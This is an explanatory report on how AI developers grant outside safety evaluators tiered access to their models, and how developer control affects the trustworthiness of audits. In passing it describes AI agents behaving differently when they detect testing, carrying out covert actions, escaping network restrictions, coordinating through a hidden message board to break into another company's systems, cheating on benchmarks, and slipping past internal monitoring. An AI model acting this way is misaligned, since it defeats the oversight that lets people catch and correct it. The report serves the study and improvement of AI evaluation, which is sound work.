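# Objections to developer-controlled tiered access for AI safety research

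## What tiered access is and why developers offer it

Under developer-controlled tiered access, a company that builds an artificial intelligence model gives different outsiders different permissions to use or inspect it, and decides who gets which. The arrangement exists because the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, on their own servers. Customers reach the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of queries automatically. Safeguards limit what comes back. The model is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters called classifiers scan prompts and answers for dangerous content.

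An ordinary customer can learn a good deal about a model this way. Some safety questions require more access, which only the developer can grant if the model is closed. Developers grant it through access tiers, which are sets of permissions that one class of outsiders has and others lack. Many of the outsiders who want the higher tiers are third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models or practices. Five of them come up repeatedly. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models. Redwood Research works on ways to keep an AI system under control even if it is acting against its operators. Irregular is a security company that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models both before and after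 release.

### Three depths of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrowed three terms from software testing to describe how much of a model's inner workings an evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) later grouped specific permissions under each term.

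With black-box access, an evaluator submits inputs and sees outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count access as black-box when the developer adds the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, or a switch that turns off the filters. Evaluators can use such access to find out whether a determined user could get attack instructions out of the model. Evaluators with no access before release can find this out only once the public has the model too.

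Grey-box access covers part of a model's internals. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which record on a logarithmic scale the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while it processes a prompt. Charnock and colleagues also include the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the evaluator's own data. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator test how easily the model's refusals can be removed, which prompts alone cannot show. Casper and colleagues point to several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

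White-box access gives a tester a model's weights, all its activations, and its gradients, which show how each internal number would have to shift to change a given output. Its most pressing use at present is studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave better in the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) collects the evidence. Anthropic's staff examined Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners, with probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. They found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. When they suppressed the internal representation of being in a test, in both Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour became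 somewhat more common. A tester who can only read a few activations cannot run the suppression experiment, because it requires overwriting activations while the model runs.

Anthropic ran both experiments itself, so they show what the tools can do but not that outsiders have access to them. Apollo had some of this access in a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers could edit the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 assumed it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box methods on a closed model.

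Researchers define the box categories differently. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count only fine-tuning in which the evaluator writes the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. The categories also don't show whether safeguards have been reduced, and a model with its filters off may be dangerous to share even as a black box. In this report, "deep access" therefore means anything beyond ordinary querying, including reduced safeguards and entry to a company's internal systems.

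Casper and colleagues call one intermediate form of access "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator can run any white-box procedure on the model, but the computation happens on the developer's servers and the evaluator cannot copy the weights. Much of the argument over how much access outsiders can safely have depends on whether anyone can build this well. Casper and colleagues describe building an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure as an open research problem.

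### Why queries alone fall short

Testers cannot try every possible prompt, so a tester who finds no failure has learned only that the prompts tried did not cause one. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, the auditor can collect answers and check them for slant. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics, which is better evidence than a sample of answers that it will not act on them.

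The inference is only as reliable as the classifier, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are immature. Their other objections do not depend on interpretability. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A tester who sees only final outputs cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked its output.

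*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, arguing that it is the minimum for an informative audit, carries less risk than deeper forms of access, and gives results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Both positions treat querying as necessary and disagree mainly about how often it is enough. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the literature, interviewed AI researchers and found that basic querying sufficed for many evaluations then current. The researchers they interviewed doubted that this would last. Evaluation awareness has since confirmed their doubts, at least for tests of deception, because the behavioural evidence that queries produce is less reliable when a model recognises the test.

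Evaluators also need more than a view inside the model. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues add time, and combine all these elements into three access levels, which they map onto the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

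| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Standing under the Code, as Charnock and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
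| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

In practice, access has fallen short of even the lowest level, AL1, at least in the time evaluators get. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues still judge AL2 to be clearly within reach for the leading companies, because they think its remaining security risks are small and can be contained with familiar measures.

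### The tiers in force in late 2026

In the broadest tier, anyone with a paid subscription or an API account can use Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards in most Claude applications pass flagged questions about cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged questions about biology to Opus 5. A researcher who tests Fable for dangerous knowledge through those applications may therefore be measuring one of the Opus models instead.

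Credits for researchers make the same access cheaper. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which are valid for a year and only on publicly available models. Recipients must still follow its ordinary usage policies. Anthropic's program, as the company described it in May 2025, gave free credits for safety research and excluded nonpublic models. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a stipend, computing resources and mentorship from OpenAI staff. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows get no access to internal systems.

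Verified access for security work does change what a model will do. Defenders need to write exploits and dissect malware, and safeguards against attackers get in their way. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sorts applicants into three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
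- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, for organisations only, with up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers in the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red unlocks models trained specifically for security work. By OpenAI's own figures, the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, and with 2.0% under Blue access. The specialised GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available through Red, complied with 95.0%. According to its programme page, *Daybreak*, OpenAI has since committed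 $1 billion in subsidised access over six months.

Anthropic initially restricted its Mythos models to chosen partners, giving Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. When it launched the next generation in June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. The current pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are related in the same way, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the restricted version as open to vetted security and life-science organisations. The distinction between partners and verified customers has since become less clear, because every tier of the Cyber Verification Program now includes Mythos models.

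Pre-release evaluation contracts are the tier closest to an audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms under which assessors receive early versions of a model and, where OpenAI considers it necessary, versions with fewer safeguards or direct access to the chain of thought. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and are offered payment that does not depend on the result, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments this way. Government testers have sometimes received more. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart several versions of their classifiers and details such as safeguard architecture and known vulnerabilities.

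The verification programmes serve people who defend networks or work in biology. Researchers who want to study deception in the model itself can get cheaper queries through the credit schemes, but they need an agreement with the developer for deeper access.

### The case for tiers

Tiered access is based on structured access, which Bucknall and Trager, following Toby Shevlane, describe as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", designed to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or escaping the limits by modifying or copying it. Bucknall and Trager asked what minimum access each kind of safety research needs. They divided access into querying, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information, and found that the needs differ widely. Research on the internal workings of models requires most of these. Some researchers had dropped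 projects because they could not get the access they needed. Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API with log-probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and families of related models, at least for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". Even this fairly generous proposal requires someone to judge trust and relevance.

One argument for tiered access is that deeper access makes safety testing more rigorous. It reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability, and with more time and context it also reduces false alarms. Charnock and colleagues add that governments and customers have more reason to believe a safety claim that outsiders could check properly.

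But the permissions that help an evaluator would also help an attacker, and a developer that had to offer them to everyone would probably offer very few. Anthropic says it kept Mythos from general release because the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could be used for attacks or dangerous weapons. Some kind of gate seems hard to avoid between a model that complies with 95% of advanced hacking requests and one that complies with 1.5%.

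The developer also runs the servers and knows how the system works. OpenAI wanted to test how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, which required large-scale fine-tuning that few organisations outside the major laboratories could carry out. OpenAI did the training itself and had outsiders review the method, and their comments changed the final procedure. The developer is responsible for the result, too. EU rules require the company that provides the model to evaluate it, and a leak by an evaluator would expose the company's secrets and damage its reputation. Because the developer carries this liability, it is reasonable for it to want a say in who gets access.

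Rigour and the danger of misuse justify controlled access, but would justify it equally well if a regulator were in charge. Only the developer's knowledge and liability favour putting the developer in charge. Its knowledge is a good reason for it to run the infrastructure and help evaluators use it, but a much weaker reason for it to choose the evaluators. Liability gives a company grounds to exclude thieves, but it could use the same grounds to exclude people likely to find something embarrassing. Casper and colleagues expect that, without legal requirements, developers will have strong incentives to limit what auditors can access.

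Developer-controlled tiered access draws objections from two opposite sides. Some critics say that developer control lets companies choose their own examiners, protects incumbents and well-connected groups, and makes scrutiny depend on permission that the company can withdraw. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the commercial version, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Other critics object to any deep access for outsiders, whoever decides, because they believe it spreads dangerous capability through theft, leaks or misuse by the people admitted.

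Who should control access and how deep it should go are separate questions. A fair public body could still admit evaluators to a tier that is too dangerous to exist. A company could shut out all outsiders, which would address the worry about deep access but leave the public relying on the company's own claims. The remedies also conflict, since giving critics a right of access means letting more people in, while tighter security usually means letting in fewer.

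## Developers choosing their own examiners

A company that decides who gets deep access to its model also decides who can examine that model properly. Critics argue that this makes the results less trustworthy, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A developer loses something when an outsider publishes an unfavourable finding.
2. Discretion over access lets the developer choose who examines the model, what question the examiner asks, and when.
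3. Developers use these choices to avoid unfavourable findings, or evaluators expect them to and adapt in advance.
4. So a favourable result from an examiner the developer chose is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

A developer that chooses its own examiners can get a favorable report without any dishonesty, because it can pick the examiner least likely to find problems, even if that examiner reports everything they find.

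The first premise needs a qualification, because a developer also loses when nobody finds the flaw. In 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI would have preferred to learn about the weakness earlier. But companies have much less reason to want flaws published than to want them found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says developers are likely to worry that evaluators working inside the company will uncover improprieties and create legal or reputational trouble. The sums at stake can be very large. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and gave its safety measures a lot of space in its presentation to investors (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*,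 2026). The selection argument therefore applies mainly to published verdicts and has less force against testing that a company commissions to fix its own product.

### How much a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 30% of models have a serious flaw, and that a sound model gets a clean report 95% of the time. Suppose also that a rigorous examiner misses 30% of serious flaws and a lenient one misses 70%.

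Out of 1,000 models, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. The rigorous examiner gives clean reports to 665 sound models and 90 flawed ones, so about 12% of the models with clean reports are flawed. The lenient examiner clears the same 665 sound models but 210 flawed ones, which makes about 24%. In general, if p is the prior chance of a flaw, m the examiner's miss rate and c the share of sound models that pass, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

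p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × c).

A clean report from the rigorous examiner lowers the estimated risk from 30% to 12%, while one from the lenient examiner lowers it only to 24%. Readers can allow for this difference if they know the miss rate, m, but outsiders usually have no way of measuring it. If they mistake the lenient examiner for the rigorous one, they will put the remaining risk at 12% when it should be 24%.

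Letting developers choose their examiners can do harm even when every available examiner is rigorous. Suppose a developer can go to a second examiner whenever the first finds a flaw, and can keep the first report private. If the two examiners' misses are independent, a flawed model ends up with a clean report 51% of the time instead of 30%. The chance that a model with a clean report is flawed rises from 12% to about 18%. This version of the objection applies only if the developer controls publication as well as selection.

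Choosing a lenient examiner makes reports of flaws less reliable, but much less so than reassuring reports. When the lenient examiner reports a flaw, the model is flawed 72% of the time, compared with 86% for the rigorous examiner. The selection argument therefore gives little reason to discount alarming reports from chosen examiners, though it is a reason to discount reassuring ones.

### Who held the choice in 2024, and who holds it now

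The second premise, that developers have this discretion, is well documented. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examines the access that six companies gave outside researchers: OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. Harrington and Vermeulen read company policies and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, and updated their survey of company programmes that August. They left out Meta's Llama 2 because anyone could download its weights.

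They found that developers controlled access to their own programmes, and so could favour research that matched their internal priorities or was "less commercially threatening". Many application forms asked for the researcher's profile and research plan. The authors accepted these as valid screening criteria, but pointed out that they also let a company give low priority to legitimate requests that did not suit it. Cohere and OpenAI published the topics that interested them most, which may have influenced what researchers proposed. OpenAI acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 for flaws before release were skewed towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain, and later recruited more widely.

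This is good evidence that companies had the power to choose, but weaker evidence of how they used it. Policies and interviews can show that a company was able to sideline an awkward proposal without showing how often this happened. The evidence also describes the industry as it was in 2024.

Access has become much deeper since then, at least for a few organisations. The biggest change is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan,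 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and named two more evaluators: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar commitment, but as of 19 October the company had not published a plan.

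A permanent arrangement takes away much of the developer's control over when a model is assessed, because an evaluator who is always there can also examine it at times that are inconvenient for the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of timings for embedded assessments, from visits at the developer's discretion to unannounced visits at the evaluator's, and recommend continuous assessment.

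Anthropic has also limited its choice of examiner. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports. It also says that reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company's public mission, has had to approve the selection, and it can request a review itself. These are real constraints, and Harrington and Vermeulen found nothing like them two years earlier, but Anthropic still proposes the names. Unless the Trust requests one, a full external review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would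 consider important.

For most other testing, the safety frameworks let the company decide whether to involve outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy that evaluations are conducted "internally and by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's inclusion of external evaluations "as appropriate". This discretion can be reasonable, since a minor update may not justify an outside examination and a qualified evaluator may be busy. But a promise without criteria for what counts as appropriate is almost impossible to break. If a company skips an examination, outsiders cannot tell whether it expected to learn nothing or wanted to avoid an embarrassing result.

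The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, takes a similar position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work and never a replacement for it. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they think is most likely to produce a meaningful result. Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biology.

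An assessor who repeats the developer's tests can catch errors in them but does not choose what they measure. One who brings their own methods may find a risk the company never looked for. The Forum thinks repeating the developer's tests may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds and that independent methods become more useful as models get close to them. That is a sensible use of scarce testers, but the developer usually makes the first estimate of how close its model is. The Forum lists independence of judgment among the marks of a good assessment but sets no rule about who selects the assessor. It also accepts open-ended assessments by company staff if they are sufficiently independent of the teams running the main tests. In the document, the Forum describes what member companies do or have considered and does not claim to set a standard.

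### Whether developers use the choice

The dispute is over the third premise. Critics tend to conflate several things a developer or evaluator might do, each of which would leave different evidence.

Deliberate exclusion means keeping an examiner out because of what they might find. An examiner's absence alone does not prove it. Proof would require a record of the company's reasons, or a pattern of the company refusing critics more often than equally qualified applicants.

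The absence of an outside examiner can mislead, because the developer may have had a fair reason to withhold access. In 2023 the leading companies agreed to let the UK AI Security Institute test their models before deployment, but Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta went on to release models without giving it access. The companies reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries, and complained that the institute would not explain its methods, how long testing would take or how it would give feedback. Some of that may have been an excuse, but unclear procedures are also a fair reason to hesitate over sharing an unreleased product.

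Something similar seemed to happen in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. About two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. By 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was promising that the institute would keep its early access,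 according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The White House request accounts for the later delay and perhaps for the Mythos decision too, so the institute's absence was weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny.

A developer could also admit examiners but prefer sympathetic ones, perhaps without intending to. A manager may find one team constructive and another exhausting, and invite the constructive team back. The most direct test would be to plant known flaws in a model, have both examiners chosen by the developer and examiners chosen by someone else look for them, and compare how many each group missed. That would measure m from the worked example. Weaker evidence of favoritism would include evaluators losing work after critical reports, or staff moving back and forth between evaluator and developer.

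The evidence for this kind of bias comes mostly from other fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. It proposes public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff can move between auditor and client, which would at least make the warning signs visible. There is much less evidence about AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into when, why and how they can be swayed, and suggests building on studies of bias in auditors' professional judgment. It's reasonable to expect similar pressures in AI, but nobody can yet measure them.

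A company can steer research by controlling which questions get studied, even if it doesn't choose lenient examiners. It could invite very strict evaluators to study a danger it is happy to discuss, and admit nobody to study one that could cost it money. To detect this, an outsider would compare the projects researchers proposed with the ones the company approved. Harrington and Vermeulen found that outside testing before release mostly followed the companies' own risk priorities, biosecurity in particular. They also found that leading developers gave researchers no access to training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney were facing legal claims over copyrighted material at the time. Audits of LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train some image generators, had found racist content and child sexual abuse material. The commercial motive for withholding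 training data is unusually clear, although a company with nothing to hide might also withhold it to protect trade secrets.

Test conditions can also affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute experiment on how well models carry out cyberattacks. When the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An examiner limited to the smaller budget would have reported, in good faith, that the model was less dangerous. A developer that controls an examiner's credits and time can therefore lower the estimate of danger without interfering with the examiner's conclusions.

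OpenAI, by contrast, gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's strongest performance and asks them to state plainly when a score is only a lower bound. It also supplied the malicious requests on which the institute tested GPT‑5.5's safeguards. The institute found a single method of attack that got harmful answers across those requests. OpenAI did not get a clean result by supplying the requests, but the test did not show how the safeguards would have done on requests the institute chose itself.

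Self-censorship is the hardest of these to observe, because the company does nothing while the evaluator drops a line of inquiry or softens a sentence to protect the relationship. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. Evidence of self-censorship might come from comparing drafts with published reports, from anonymous surveys, or from watching whether an evaluator becomes more critical after gaining another route to the model. Harrington and Vermeulen heard unease about legal retaliation, especially over research that threatened developers' interests, and Longpre and colleagues' proposal for a safe harbour responds to the same worry.

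Adan and colleagues suggest asking whether evaluators can choose their targets without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue across model releases, and test adversarially without risking their access. They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Groups that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding or model access behind it had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's consent. The study shows that many evaluators are in a position where self-censorship would be tempting, but it does not measure how many censor themselves.

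Steering has the best support of the four, because companies have openly kept some subjects off limits. The record on deliberate exclusion is ambiguous, and the cases for sympathetic selection and self-censorship rest on incentives and analogies. This evidence justifies trusting a clean report somewhat less when the developer chose the examiner, but not by as much as the gap between 12% and 24%.

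### Replies to the argument

Defenders of developer choice can answer that reputation keeps examiners rigorous. On this view, a developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims gains nothing from hiring a lenient examiner, and *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. But reputation works this way only if somebody can tell good work from bad, and in the worked example the rigorous and the lenient examiner issue identical clean reports. The difference becomes visible when a missed flaw causes an incident, which may be too late, or when a second examiner looks at the same model, which requires access.

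Anthropic does not pay METR for its embedded work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, IT之家 reports. This removes the most familiar conflict of interest in auditing, where the client pays the auditor. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and an organisation that exists to examine the most advanced models cannot do its job or keep its standing in the field without it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its rule against reviewers who depend *entirely* on AI companies, though a specialist evaluator will always depend on them to some extent.

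A more concrete reply is that chosen evaluators do publish criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator with a record of unwelcome findings probably has a lower miss rate, so its reassuring findings deserve more trust too, including METR's agreement in the same review that catastrophic risk from those models was low. The review also counts against the view that Anthropic picks only friendly examiners, since Anthropic gave METR more access after working with it for a year. But METR's record doesn't show that an evaluator with no such history is reliable, and it gives no information about the questions that no evaluator was invited to ask.

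Someone has to select the examiners, and the Frontier Model Forum is right that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. But as with the wider case for tiers, that does not make the company under examination the right selector. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors station resident examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits the depth of access but not the choice of examiner, because the supervisor assigns examiners to a bank. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A public selector could have biases of its own, and the White House's request in September shows that a government can also keep an examiner out.

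Some people can test an AI system without being chosen by its developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between in-house, contracted and fully independent testing. Independent testers bring a wider range of expertise, respond quickly to new problems, and have no relationship with the developer to protect. But they have only the same access as ordinary users, and only after a product is released.

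*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* also recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right. This would help no matter who chooses the examiner. At present, an examiner who gets a week and a narrow set of permissions may find nothing, and readers may take that for a pass. If the examiner could publish a finding that the access was too limited to support a conclusion, a developer would gain much less by restricting the examination.

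## What admitted evaluators may see and publish

Even a rigorous and impartial evaluator may be unable to examine a model properly. Once a developer admits an evaluator, they must agree on what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what may be published. The developer usually has the stronger negotiating position because it can refuse to sign.

An evaluator's independence after admission has seven parts. If the developer limits any of them, the final report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches nearly all harmful actions by the AI agents it uses internally, and asks an outside evaluator to check this claim.

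- Scope means the questions and systems the evaluator may examine. If the agreement covers only agents that write code, the evaluator can truthfully report that monitoring worked without ever looking at the agents that run training jobs.
- Information means the data, documents, systems and staff the evaluator can reach. An evaluator who finds no missed incidents in a batch of logs may not know how the company chose the batch.
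- Time limits how far the evaluator can pursue a lead. After two weeks, "we found no way past the monitor" may mean that the evaluator had to abandon a promising attack.
- Money includes fees, free computing and the hope of future work. An evaluator who wants to be invited back can choose the milder of two accurate words.
- Editorial control is the evaluator's power to decide what its published report says. Without it, the company can insist that the worst finding go in an appendix.
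- Redaction is the removal of particular facts before publication. If the company takes out the monitor's failure rate, "monitoring has some weaknesses" is equally true at 2% and at 40%.
- Freedom to say what access the company refused is the last part. Without it, readers may assume that the evaluator saw everything it asked for.

Evaluators can publish a narrow, rushed and heavily redacted report without misleading anyone if they can list its gaps, because readers can then allow for what is missing. Editorial control doesn't guarantee this, because evaluators can have the right to decide what their report concludes but no right to show the evidence.

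### Three weeks inside Anthropic's monitoring

METR's review of Anthropic in March 2026 is good evidence that evaluators with close access can find problems ordinary testing would miss. The METR employee who attacked the monitoring systems found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, one of which allowed agent activity to escape monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR described that vulnerability as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model through an API would have had little chance of finding it.

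The assessment was small, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR gave Anthropic a full 26-page report and showed some of its own staff a redacted version, while the public got a much shorter account. Keeping live vulnerabilities secret is easy to defend, since attackers could use the details, but it leaves readers little basis for judging how serious the flaws were. Charnock and colleagues also note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had declined to fix it. Anthropic did act quickly on some of the serious findings.

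METR later repeated the exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for detecting misalignment in its internal agents and also found several new vulnerabilities. That makes it less likely that Anthropic's monitoring was unusually weak.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation began after the damage was done. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for six days to find out how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

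OpenAI and the evaluators agreed the scope on 29 July. The evaluators would answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but both fell outside the investigation. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The evaluators could therefore report in detail on what the agents did in those 18 days, but could say very little about whether it would happen again.

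Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself, ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour. The evaluators concluded that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it is also fairly comfortable for OpenAI. The investigation's scope excluded the less comfortable question of what training had contributed.

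The evaluators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The evaluators could not pull data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more, and OpenAI provided additional datasets several times. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

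To check how complete this material was, the evaluators took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their collection. They concluded they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An evaluator can use this kind of check to test a developer's selection of evidence without access to everything.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the evaluators back twice to address gaps in earlier versions of their report, and each time they learned substantially more and revised it. If they had stopped after two days, they could have published an honest report that left out much of what they later learned.

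The evaluators had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI. Sol was also the other model in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The evaluators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they could not have finished the analysis in the time available without its computing power and the higher usage limits it gave them.

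A month before the report came out, METR described what a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the evaluators spoke with nine researchers in some depth and got most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model or search its training data.

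OpenAI agreed from the start that the evaluators could describe the broad scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The terms were restrictive, but Wijk and colleagues described the limits in enough detail that a careful reader is unlikely to mistake the report for a full account.

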